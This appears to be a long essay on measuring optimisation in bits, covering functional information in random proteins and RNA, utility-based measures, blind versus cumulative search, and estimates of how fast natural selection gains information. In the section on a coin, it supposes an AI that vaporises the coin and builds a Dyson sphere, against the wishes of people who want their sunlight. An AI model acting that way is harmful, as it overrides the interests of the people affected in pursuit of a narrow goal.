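A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that learning how an agent works shouldn't make its results any less optimised. If bits measure surprise, the tidying robot seems to lose its optimisation power once we know exactly what it will do, because a tidy room no longer surprises us.

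This mixes up two sets of probabilities. The baseline consists of the probabilities for the room *without* the robot, so knowing more about the robot doesn't change it. Someone who becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy should give the robot a higher score, not a lower one. We could even measure the baseline by preparing many untidy rooms and putting robots in only half of them.

But the objection does point to a limit. If we knew exactly how one particular room would have looked without the robot, the baseline would give that outcome a probability of 1. The robot would then score zero if that outcome was at least as good as the actual one, or infinity if it was worse. To get a useful figure, we have to choose a range of cases for the baseline to cover, such as rooms of a certain kind. In laboratory experiments, researchers can create the baseline themselves, so another commenter's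 view that working out the default distribution is basically "the entire problem" is too pessimistic there.

### Random proteins and RNA

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems. Biologists can estimate scores for short molecules by making trillions of random ones and testing how many perform a given function.

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced *functional information* for this purpose in 2003. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* gives the formula as

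I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

where x is a function, such as binding to a certain molecule, Eₓ is a degree of that function, and F(Eₓ) is the share of all possible configurations that achieve at least that degree. This is optimisation power with the degree of function as the ordering and a random configuration as the baseline. If no configuration can perform the function at all, functional information is undefined. (A later paper, *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, suggests that functional information could play the role in a law of evolving systems that mass or energy plays in other laws.)

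The 2007 paper estimates that about 1,000 sequences of ten letters would bring the fire brigade quickly to roughly the right place. There are 26¹⁰ such sequences, so a successful one has about 37 bits of functional information. (The paper gives 36, which seems to be a small slip.)

The paper also tests the idea on Avida, a system of small computer programs that can copy themselves and mutate. The researchers generated ten million random programs, each a list of 300 instructions, and counted how often each one performed a simple logical operation. Functional information rose unevenly with the number of operations, with gaps that appeared every time they repeated the experiment, including one just above 48 operations. They suggest that there are several distinct kinds of solution, each with its own maximum. By contrast, when they ranked random strings of 100 digits by how many times the digit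 1 appeared, they got a smooth curve.

Sampling can only measure fairly common functions. A sample of ten million programs can detect nothing rarer than one in ten million, which is 23 bits. There are 26 possible instructions, so a program that was the single best of its length would score about 1,410 bits.

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, searched a much larger sample of 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids. They selected those that could bind to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, explains that the successful proteins were easier to identify because each protein was still attached to the RNA that encoded it.

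The search produced four new ATP-binding proteins, which seemed unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein. Four successes in 6 × 10¹² proteins is one in 1.5 × 10¹², or about 40 bits. The figure is rough because four is a small number and the procedure may have lost some proteins that could bind ATP. If it lost nine out of ten, the score would fall to 37 bits. The score also depends on the experiment's threshold for success, since a protein only had to bind ATP well enough for the researchers to recover it.

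The library contained almost none of the roughly 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences of 80 amino acids, but a random sample can estimate the share that would pass the test without covering them all. If the 40-bit figure is right, about 10⁹² sequences would pass. For comparison, experiments with random RNA and DNA have found that roughly one sequence in 10¹⁰ binds to dyes and other small molecules, which is about 33 bits.

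Doing a job *better* also takes more bits, and experiments with RNA give an idea of how many. In *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004) compared eleven RNA structures that bind to GTP, a close chemical relative of ATP, and measured how much information it takes to specify each one. A tenfold increase in binding strength required about 10 more bits, which makes the structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences.

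According to *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, the strongest of the eleven binds nearly 900 times as tightly as the weakest. On this trend, the strongest should score about 29 bits more. The paper puts one of the stronger structures at about 45 bits, or one random sequence in 35 trillion. Researchers can start with as many as 10¹⁶ random RNA molecules, which should include nearly 300 such sequences.

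These figures are probably somewhat too high as optimisation scores. Carothers and colleagues measured the information in one structure at a time, but the formula counts every sequence that binds at least as well, whatever its structure. If all eleven structures were equally rare and bound equally well, the target would be eleven times larger and the score 3.5 bits lower. There may also be undiscovered structures that bind well, which would lower the score further.

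The baseline can change even within this kind of experiment. In *Isolation of high-affinity GTP aptamers from partially structured RNA libraries*, Davis and Szostak (2002) started with a mixture of random and partly structured sequences. If a good binder is 100 times as common among the partly structured sequences, it scores 6.6 bits less against them than against the random ones, because the chemists had already done some of the optimisation when they designed the library.

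None of these experiments measures how many bits evolution contributed to the proteins in living cells. Those proteins mostly descend from other working proteins, so copying and mutation without selection would be a better baseline than a random sequence.

### How much better an outcome is

Functional information and Yudkowsky's measure both use only the ranking of outcomes. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, the second best scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that it should score higher in the first case.

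The problem is more serious for plans with uncertain results. The natural way to score such a plan is to average the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but this can favour a plan with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. A plan that always gives 3 scores 0.58 bits. A plan that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability scores 0.79 bits on average, because the outcomes score 0 and 1.58 bits. But its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the first plan and 2.33 for doing nothing.

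A better measure would use utilities, but utilities have no natural unit or zero point. We can multiply them all by 10 or add 100 to each, and they still represent the same preferences, much as a temperature is the same in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So a good measure should give the same result after either change.

Alex Altair tried to define optimisation power as a rate in 2012. Write U for expected utility and U′ for how fast it is changing. He wanted the score to be positive when U is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because optimisers often use their gains to make further gains. U′ alone meets the first condition but not the second. U′/U meets the second, but it has the wrong sign when utility is negative. If U is −10 and rises by 1 a year, the score is −0.1. He tentatively settled on

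optimisation power = U′ ⁄ |U|

where |U| is the size of U without its sign. This doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities by 10, but it does if we add 100. Altair replied that utility may have a natural zero after all, because a process with no resources can't do anything. But running out of resources isn't the same as reaching a worthless outcome. A firefighter may use the last of the water to put out the fire. One commenter preferred plain U′, and thought exponential growth *should* require increasing optimisation power.

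*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility from the worst outcome, w. Instead of asking what share of the baseline *probability* lies in outcomes at least as good as x, it asks what share of the baseline's expected utility above the worst comes from them. With p(y) for the baseline probability of y and u(y) for its utility, this gives

score of x = −log₂ ( sum of p(y) × [u(y) − u(w)] over all y ≥ x ⁄ the same sum over all y )

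Neither multiplying the utilities nor adding a constant changes the score. But the measure doesn't solve the problem of the three outcomes. The worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the top two always provide all the utility, and the second best scores zero however good it is.

The essay also rejects the measure because it claims that adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can make the score as low as we like. Adding one actually raises the score. If utility is the number of ones, a string with nine ones scores 5.68 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises that to 6.53 bits, almost the same as the basic score of 6.54. The differences between real outcomes become tiny compared with their distance from the impossible one, so the measure does little more than add up probabilities. The essay is still right that an impossible outcome shouldn't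 affect the score.

John Wentworth suggested another link between utility and bits. We can turn utilities into a probability distribution in which the probability of an outcome x is proportional to 2 to the power of u(x), then design a code that gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions. Better outcomes then have shorter descriptions, so the results of a plan with higher expected utility take fewer bits to describe on average. But each unit of utility saves exactly one bit, so the bits are just units of utility, and multiplying the utilities by 10 multiplies the saving by 10.

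Scott Garrabrant proposed scoring a plan by the smallest disturbance to the baseline that could achieve at least as much expected utility. A plan that turns the world upside down for a small gain gets credit only for the gain. If p is the baseline and p′ some other distribution, one way to measure the disturbance is

D(p′‖p) = sum of p′(x) × log₂( p′(x) ⁄ p(x) ) over all x

With this choice, guaranteeing the single best outcome scores the same as under Yudkowsky's formula. Forcing a fair coin to land heads, for example, scores 1 bit. (The original version swaps p and p′, which gives forcing the coin an infinite score.) However, the score of a gamble is no longer the average of the scores of its parts. If somebody forces the coin half the time and leaves it alone otherwise, it lands heads 75% of the time, which scores 0.19 bits instead of 0.5.

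A commenter suggested to Altair that a simpler method is to count how many standard deviations a result is above the average option. A string with nine ones is 2.53 standard deviations above the average. But this measure is sensitive to rare disasters. If the all-zeros string had a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, the same string with nine ones would be only 0.16 standard deviations above average.

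The table shows how these measures score a plan that is certain to give nine ones, when fair coins are the baseline and utility is the number of ones.

| Measure | Original utilities | All multiplied by 10 | 100 added to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score | 6.54 | 6.54 | 6.54 |
| Altair's, as a single step from 5 to 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 |
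| Wentworth's saving in bits | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Smallest disturbance | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Standard deviations above average | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

No measure can have every property we might want. A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proves that if a measure ranks plans in the same order as expected utility, and gives a gamble the average of its outcomes' scores, then it must be expected utility in different units. For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between two reference outcomes. If those are all ones and all zeros, the score for raising the average number of ones from five to nine is 0.4. This score is clear and often useful, but anyone with a utility function could already calculate it.

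Altair later came to think that optimisation needs only an ordering. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that utilities are for agents that choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of B versus a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of A. Natural selection makes no such choice, because mutations simply occur and some of their carriers die. He is right that selection doesn't weigh up gambles, but an ordering leaves out the size of fitness differences. That size affects selection, since a variant with a large advantage usually spreads faster than one with a small advantage.

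### The score as a tail probability

The reader who found a gap in Yudkowsky's reasoning about evidence compared the score to a *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Optimisation power is minus the logarithm of the same kind of probability, with "at least as good" in place of "at least as extreme". Statisticians often warn against treating a p-value as the strength of the evidence, partly because it also counts more extreme results that didn't happen.

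The ten-digit strings show how poorly a score can reflect the evidence about a string's source. Suppose a string came either from a fair coin or from a coin that lands on one 90% of the time. A string with seven ones scores 2.54 bits, yet it is evidence for the fair coin, which gives exactly seven ones 11.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the loaded coin. Nine ones are about 40 times as probable with the loaded coin as with the fair one.

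To turn a score into evidence of an optimiser, we need to know what scores an optimiser would be likely to get. If it were equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100 bits, a score of s bits would give about s − 6.1 bits of evidence. A 10-bit outcome would then favour an optimiser by about 15 to 1, and any outcome below 6.1 bits would count against one.

Despite this objection, the score can still measure achievement. For this purpose we should include the better outcomes that didn't happen, because we are asking how hard the result is to match.

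### Solving a puzzle twice

Another reader imagined a machine that always reaches the best of a puzzle's eight possible positions, which scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, the total is 6 bits, even though the machine is no better at solving puzzles.

The name "power" is misleading here because the 6 bits are a total, and the 3 bits per puzzle are closer to what we mean by the machine's ability. The total is reasonable as long as somebody scrambles the puzzle between attempts. There are then 64 possible pairs of final positions, and in only one of them is the puzzle solved both times. Otherwise, the puzzle would stay solved without the machine, so the second attempt would score zero.

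The average over a few attempts can be misleading too. The reader also considered a machine that sometimes reaches the best position, worth 3 bits, and sometimes the second best, worth 2 bits. If it reaches the best position once in three attempts, it averages 2.33 bits. But a machine that nearly always reaches the best position, and would average almost 3 bits in the long run, could get the same result through bad luck.

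Adding up scores creates a worse problem, because a machine without any skill can accumulate a high total. If no two positions tie, a machine that leaves the puzzle in a random position averages 1.09 bits per attempt, so after 100 attempts it will have a total of about 109 bits. We can't interpret that total as we would a single score of 109 bits, which would be almost impossible to get by chance. To score a long series fairly, we have to rank whole series, for example by their totals, and ask how often the baseline would produce one at least as good.

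### An agent that cares about one coin

A third reader described an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, to power an endless search for any sign that the coin survived. Its score is still slightly less than 1 bit, since an ordinary coin would have avoided heads at least half the time.

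The reader is right about the number, because no process can score more than −log₂ of the baseline probability of its best outcomes, which for this goal is about 1 bit. Whether this is a defect depends on what we want to know. The coin's owner could have got the same result half the time by doing nothing, so the AI achieved very little with the coin.

The sphere doesn't affect the score because it isn't part of the criterion. If we rank outcomes by how much starlight somebody has captured, the same events score an enormous number of bits. If we rank them by the preferences of people who wanted to keep their sunlight, the AI has done terribly. An agent that scores low under its own criterion can therefore still be powerful or harmful.

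We can also score the AI's *plan*, as Yudkowsky suggests for cases where we know the probable consequences. Many plans give the coin an even chance of avoiding heads, but far fewer make heads almost impossible. If only one plan in a trillion would make success as certain as the AI's actual plan does, the plan scores 40 bits, even though the outcome scores only 1 bit.

Neither figure measures effort. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the best possible world scores far higher than the taco.

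## Whether a measure for evolving populations must include a rate

The score leaves out the number of attempts as well as the effort behind each one. That matters for natural selection, which works by trial and error over many generations. The argument that a measure for evolving populations must include time goes like this:

1. In a finite outcome space, a blind sampler that can draw any outcome has the same small chance of drawing the best one on every trial.
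2. The chance that it still hasn't drawn the best outcome therefore shrinks towards zero as the trials go on.
3. So blind sampling reaches the highest possible score in the end, and selection can't beat that.
4. Eventual success therefore can't separate selection from chance.
5. Selection and chance do differ in how long they take, so a useful measure has to include time.

### Blind and cumulative search

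Suppose a blind searcher tosses ten coins and tosses them all again unless they show ten ones. Each trial succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024. Write m for the average number of trials. The searcher always makes one trial, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m. This gives m = 1/p, or 1,024 trials. (The earlier average of 512.5 was for searchers who never look at the same string twice.)

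A cumulative searcher starts from a string with five ones, flips one randomly chosen digit at each trial, and keeps the change only if it adds a one. At first, half of all flips add a one, so the first improvement takes two trials on average. Later improvements take longer on average because fewer zeros remain.

| Step | Chance that a flip helps | Average trials | Bits gained | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
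| 5 to 6 ones | 5/10 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 6 to 7 ones | 4/10 | 2.5 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 7 to 8 ones | 3/10 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| 8 to 9 ones | 2/10 | 5 | 2.35 | 0.47 |
| 9 to 10 ones | 1/10 | 10 | 3.46 | 0.35 |
| Whole climb | | 22.8 | 9.32 | 0.41 |

The total is 10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1, or about 22.8 trials. Starting from all zeros would add only about 6.5. The gap between the two searchers widens quickly as the strings get longer. With 100 digits, blind search needs about 10³⁰ trials, while cumulative search from a start of 50 ones needs about 450.

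Richard Dawkins made the same comparison in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each of the line's 28 characters could be one of 26 letters or a space. That makes 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible sequences, so the line is a target of about 133 bits. Drawing a trillion random sequences a second, it would take on average about 27 billion times the present age of the universe to find it.

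Dawkins's program started with a random sequence, made copies with occasional errors, picked the copy most like the target, and repeated the process from that copy. It reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations on its first three runs, a rate of roughly two to three bits per generation.

Those figures are well within what selection can do. If each generation had 100 copies, picking one of them could make any result at most 100 times as probable as picking at random would, which is worth log₂100, or 6.6 bits. Reaching a 133-bit target reliably would then take at least 20 generations. Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it has a distant target and natural selection doesn't.

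*The First World Takeover* (2008), Yudkowsky's account of the origin of life, describes the universe before life as a blind search. A star that burned for unusually long didn't pass on its characteristics to other stars, so later stars were no more likely to burn as long. An observer would have had to look through about a trillion things to find one with 40 bits of optimisation.

The first molecule to copy itself changed this in two ways. Suppose it had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of forming, and then made 10¹⁰ copies. A random search would then be 10¹⁰ times as likely to find it, a gain of about 33 bits. The second change, which Yudkowsky thinks was far more important, came from copying errors. These produced similar molecules, some of which copied themselves better, and the search continued from those.

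A commenter objected that lifeless processes optimise too, since lightning finds short paths and cracks spread along the weakest line. These processes do hit small targets, but most start afresh each time. One bolt of lightning, for example, usually doesn't help the next. Rivers are a better counterexample because water deepens its channel and later water follows it, although a river doesn't make copies of itself that take other routes.

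### Finding an outcome and keeping it

The argument from time compares the best outcomes that two processes *ever* reach. If we compare their outcomes at a particular moment instead, the tie between selection and chance disappears.

Suppose the coin tosser continues after getting ten ones. Each new string is still random, so even after a million trials the latest one averages 1.08 bits. The cumulative searcher stays at ten ones and keeps scoring 10 bits. We can therefore tell the two apart by their ordinary scores, without a rate, however long they run.

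We could restore the tie by letting the coin tosser record the best string so far. But keeping good outcomes and discarding bad ones is already half of what selection does. The process still lacks inheritance, because new draws don't start from the recorded string. So the fourth step of the argument holds only for blind search with a memory, not for pure chance.

### The objection from exhaustive search

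Tim Tyler made the best-known objection to Yudkowsky's formula in a comment on *Optimization*. He wrote that if a measure ignores the number of evaluations, the time taken and the resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Such a search always gets the maximum score because it tries every outcome and keeps the best one. Tyler also asked why anyone would call the quantity "power", since it seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space.

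Stuart Armstrong replied to Tyler that deadlines already affect the outcome. If somebody is going to smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and the AI spends the year working through a list of possibilities, it achieves nothing and scores zero. Tyler largely accepted this, but pointed out that somebody has to specify the limits. Otherwise an exhaustive search gets one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong thought this was a problem only for scoring an algorithm in the abstract, because a particular machine, with its own code, hardware and power supply, has a definite speed.

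A deadline makes a big difference in the string example. Suppose each searcher has 23 trials, and the exhaustive search goes through the strings in numerical order from 0000000000. The best string it finds is 0000001111, which scores 0.27 bits. The cumulative searcher has a 61% chance of reaching ten ones in that many trials.

We can also account for the number of trials by giving the baseline the same number. The chance that t blind draws include an outcome that scores b bits is at most t/2ᵇ, so we can subtract log₂t bits from the score. We make the same correction when we choose among several criteria after seeing the outcome. Ten ones, which score 10 bits without the correction, score 5.5 bits if reached in 23 trials and 0 if reached in 1,024.

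The argument from time gives a good reason to take trials into account. The deadline and the correction both do this, and neither is a rate, so the argument doesn't show that the measure must divide bits by time.

### Tiny targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, an artificial intelligence researcher, raised a different problem in the same discussion. A tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slope is missing or leads the wrong way. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of looking for the point closest to zero. We can make the space as large and the target as improbable as we like without making the problem any harder.

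The ten-digit strings can show the opposite case. The all-ones string scores 10 bits both when more ones are better and when it is the only success and all other strings tie. Starting from five ones, the cumulative searcher reaches it in an average of 22.8 trials under the first criterion, but never moves under the second because it never finds an improvement.

One commenter suggested transforming hard problems into easy ones to make the sizes of their targets comparable. Legg agreed that this is possible, for instance by listing all outcomes from best to worst and picking the first, but making that list already requires solving the problem.

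Another reader asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that both require producing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only all zeros and all ones succeed, and a success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more sequences do that, so a success scores fewer bits. Yet the second task is hard, while a few lines of code can do the first.

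Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it, and don't notice the work of finding that program. Somebody who could only try sequences at random, and learn whether each one succeeded, would find the first task harder. He made a similar point to Legg about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the computer still had to search for good moves in every game. He therefore thought we should compare Deep Blue with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and its programmers with natural selection.

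Yudkowsky is right about the random searcher, but his point makes difficulty depend on who is searching, and the formula contains nothing about the searcher. Legg replied that Yudkowsky had offered the formula as a measure of the power of a *mind*, and that a very simple program on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. That criticism holds for a score on one chosen problem but is weaker against a score over many problems of different kinds, where a program that only moves downhill would often get stuck.

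### Power and efficiency

Yudkowsky's answer to all these objections is that they concern a second quantity, efficiency. In *Optimization* he quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained that people count lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". Trials, time and materials are likewise resources that a process uses. Bits measure what the process achieved, and bits divided by the resources used measure how efficiently it did so. On this view natural selection is powerful but inefficient. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers still can't build, but Yudkowsky calls it stupid because it used vastly more time and material than they do.

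The two quantities are worth keeping separate. The cumulative searcher gains 0.45 bits per trial going from six ones to seven, but only 0.35 going from nine to ten. Judged by rate alone, the last step looks worse than the earlier one, even though it reaches the best string.

Efficiency also depends on what we count. Suppose 1,024 people each toss ten coins at the same time, and they all toss again if nobody gets ten ones. Each round succeeds with probability 63%, so they need about 1.6 rounds on average. This blind search takes far fewer rounds than the cumulative searcher, who needs 22.8, but far more trials. Tyler complained that the formula leaves out both the number of trials and the number that have to happen one after another.

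For evolving populations, the rate could be measured per organism, per generation or per unit of time. Godfrey-Smith's types A and B differ only in how long a generation lasts, so a rate per generation can't explain why A takes over.

### How many bits selection gains per generation

Biologists and others have estimated how fast selection can go. Their answers range from a fraction of a bit per generation to dozens of bits or more, mostly because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

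Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) starts from the fact that parents can't average more than two surviving children for long, or the population would explode. If a couple has 16 children, 14 of them have to die or fail to reproduce. Selecting 2 out of 16 possibilities gives log₂(16/2), or 3 bits. He puts the figure for mammals at very roughly 1 bit per generation, since selection doesn't reliably remove the least fit. This upper limit applies to the whole population and is divided among all the genes under selection.

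Motoo Kimura, a population geneticist, had approached the question one gene at a time in *Natural Selection as the Process of Accumulating Genetic Information in Adaptive Evolution* (1961). Suppose a share p₀ of a population carries some variant of a gene. Without selection, the variant would take over by random drift with probability p₀. So if selection makes it take over, the result counts as −log₂p₀ bits. This is the formula for optimisation power, with drift as the baseline.

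A population loses some reproduction as selection accumulates these bits, because some of its members still carry the worse variant. In organisms with one copy of each gene, the losses over the whole replacement add up to about −ln p₀, however strong selection is. One unit of loss therefore corresponds to 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits. Kimura argued on theoretical grounds that a population typically loses about 0.2 units per generation, which corresponds to 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, that would come to about 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period.

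A single gene contributes very little to such a total. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a rule for how long a new variant takes to spread through a population, if it spreads at all:

generations = 2 ln(N) ⁄ s

where N is the size of the population and s is the variant's advantage. An advantage of 3% means 1.03 times as many children. In a population of 100,000, such a variant takes 768 generations. If it started as one copy in 100,000, its spread is worth 16.6 bits, or 0.022 bits per generation. A larger population needs more generations but also gains more bits, and the two effects cancel, which leaves a rate of about 0.72 × s. It would take about 46 such variants spreading at once to gain 1 bit per generation.

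In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), Robert Worden counted information in traits instead of genes. His measure is zero if the members of a population are spread evenly over all possible values of a trait, and greatest if they all have the same value. He concluded that this information can grow by at most a few bits per generation for a whole species, and by a small fraction of a bit for any one part of the body. From this he argued that at most about 5 kilobytes of genetic design information separate the human brain from the chimpanzee's. That conclusion depends on his definition, and a limit on information in traits doesn't limit how much DNA can change.

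In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for populations that reproduce sexually. His model is much like the ten-digit strings, with G digits and a fitness equal to the number of ones. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. That fits the limit for the weasel program, since keeping one in two can at most double the probability of any result. If parents also mix their digits, the gain is of the order of √G bits per generation.

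Mixing helps because a child can inherit good digits from both parents. Without it, a lineage with a good left half and a lineage with a good right half can only compete until one eliminates the other. In a population of random strings with 10,000 digits, the fitter half has about 40 more ones per string than the average. MacKay's model population goes from half ones to all ones in about 250 generations, compared with about 5,000 if it gained one good digit per generation.

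MacKay counts each correct digit as a bit, which makes early gains look larger than they would if measured as optimisation power. Against a baseline of coin tosses, a string with 5,000 ones out of 10,000 has 1.0 bits of optimisation power, and a string with 5,040 has only 2.2. Optimisation power rises faster later and matches MacKay's count at the all-ones string, which scores 10,000 bits.

The main objection to MacKay's model is that every 1 in the genome adds the same amount to fitness, whatever the other digits are. Worden replied that this is too unrealistic for the result to apply to any actual organism. "Any actual organism" is too strong, because breeders routinely improve traits that depend on many genes with small, roughly additive effects. But genes do often depend on each other, so a combination that works in one parent may fail in a child that inherits only half of it. Yudkowsky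 found MacKay's reasoning persuasive enough to write a simulation. The information that selection could maintain in it didn't grow with the square root of the genome's size, though he said he didn't fully understand how the program behaved. Another simulation contradicted his attempt to turn 1 bit per generation into a limit of 25 megabytes on the information in the human genome.

In *Accumulation and Maintenance of Information in Evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) use D(p′‖p), the same measure that gives the size of a disturbance to the baseline, to measure how far selection has shifted the probabilities of a population's possible genetic make-ups from what they would be without selection. They prove that, for any form of selection, mutation and recombination, D(p′‖p) can't grow faster per generation than the population size times the cost of selection, which depends on how much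 fitness varies.

The limit depends on population size because selection adds a little information with each new individual, by making some parents more likely than others. In a population of 10,000 in which fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, each new individual adds about 0.0072 bits, so the limit is about 72 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues also show that the information in a typical individual's genes or traits can't exceed the information in the population, and may be much lower. Keeping one particular gene fixed in its better form takes a lot of selection, but maintaining one bit takes less if many genes each carry a small part of it.

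| Estimate | Main assumptions | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Better variants replace worse ones, at a cost of about 0.2 units of reproduction | 0.29 bits |
| Yudkowsky | Selection in mammals removes about half the possibilities | At most about 1 bit |
| Worden | Information counted in traits | At most a few bits |
| MacKay, mutation only | Fitter half survives, every digit adds equally to fitness | Up to about 1 correct digit |
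| MacKay, with mixing | The same | About √G correct digits |
| Hledík and colleagues | Any selection, whole population counted | At most population size × cost of selection |

Only Kimura's figure estimates a typical speed in nature. Most of the others are limits, and a real population could be far below them, or lose information when mutation outpaces selection.

### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

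Biologists also measure rates of change without counting possible outcomes. The best-known example is the rate in the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate at which selection increases average fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much fitness differs between individuals for genetic reasons.

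In the example of types A and B, A grows at a rate of ln 2, or 0.69, per day, and B at half that. In a population with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.52 and the variance is 0.030, so by the theorem the average growth rate is rising by 0.030 per day. Once A has completely taken over, the variance is zero and selection no longer raises the average.

The population geneticist George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher meant the theorem to cover only the part of the change in fitness that selection causes directly, with the environment held constant. A population's actual fitness can change at a different rate. If a population stays the same size, for example, each parent is replaced by one survivor on average, however well adapted the population becomes. Selection keeps raising fitness, while greater crowding or better competitors lower it again.

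Price had already published a more general equation, in 1970. Take any trait z, and write w for an individual's number of offspring. A bar marks the average over the population. Then

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) ⁄ w̄ + average of (w × Δz) ⁄ w̄

Here Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and Δz is the average difference between an individual's offspring and that individual. The first term covers differences in reproduction, and the second covers changes that arise in copying.

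Suppose a population consists of two strings. One has eight ones and leaves three copies, and the other has four ones and leaves one copy. The average number of ones is 6. If copying were perfect, it would rise to (3 × 8 + 4)/4, or 7, so the first term is +1. Now suppose copying flips each digit with probability 0.1. Copies of the first string lose 0.6 ones on average, and copies of the second gain 0.2, so the second term is −0.4. The average number of ones rises by 0.6 in total.

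The trait can also be the score in bits. The two strings score 4.19 and 0.27 bits, an average of 2.23. Weighting each string by the number of copies it leaves raises the average to 3.21, so the difference in reproduction contributed 0.98 bits in one generation. This is probably the most useful rate of optimisation for an evolving population, because it excludes the effect of copying errors.

But the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population, including one where the first string left more copies by luck. It also holds for traits that nobody would count as better, and for change without improvement. We still have to choose z and find out whether the difference in reproduction came from selection or drift.

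### A law of increasing functional information

In 2023, Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and others proposed a law of nature about the direction of such changes in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. They argue that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They mean the law to cover stars and minerals as well as living things. Selection in their sense includes selection for lasting, so a stable mineral counts as a successful configuration.

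The proposed law specifies the direction of change but not its rate. The blind searcher with a notebook satisfies it, because the string in the notebook never gets worse. The cumulative searcher also satisfies it, but is 45 times faster. The law therefore omits the difference in speed on which the argument from time depends.

The law's direction is disputable too. Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, denied in a 2024 letter that evolution is driven towards more information and complexity. Cave fish have lost their eyes and tapeworms their guts, so functional information for seeing or digesting can fall in a lineage under selection. Wong and colleagues can reply that selection was favouring other functions, but this works only if biologists name those functions beforehand, since otherwise no observation could contradict the law.

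An increase can also stop. Hazen and Wong themselves distinguish open-ended from bounded evolution in a 2024 paper, with minerals as their case study. The ten-digit strings are bounded too, because no searcher can exceed 10 bits.

### Accounts of accelerating growth

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about rates in a 2008 debate on whether artificial intelligence would bring sudden, explosive growth. Yudkowsky proposed comparing "optimization power in" with "optimized products out", instead of plotting products against time. He used "power" to mean the pressure a process applies, which is an input, whereas the score in bits measures a result.

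In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection applied roughly constant pressure for very long periods, but its products appeared at an accelerating rate because each new adaptation made others possible. Only a few inventions, such as cells and sex, improved the process of selection itself. In human science, too, discoveries build on each other while the brain's basic design stays the same. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would break this pattern, because its products would include better versions of the process that produced them. He would therefore not extrapolate past growth trends to such an AI, though he would accept a modest speed-up from something like drugs that each add five IQ points.

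The debate would have been clearer with units. If we measure both selection and optimisation in bits, an asexual population that undergoes 1 bit of selection per generation can't gain more than 1 bit of optimisation per generation. The acceleration has to be in something else, such as what animals can do or how many kinds of them there are.

Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's history of early life but not his theory. In his reply, *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, he said he measured growth by realised capability, meaning population and the use of resources, and didn't try to say which innovations had caused each change. He also objected that Yudkowsky relied on a new and untested theory, while he himself used long-established ideas about innovation from social science. This is a fair point about the evidence, because researchers can count people and resources but nobody had measured "power in".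 Yudkowsky is still right that a trend is a poor guide if its causes change. Yudkowsky later restated the question in economic terms. *New report*, the 2013 post announcing his paper on the subject, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a mind improves by using its abilities to improve itself.

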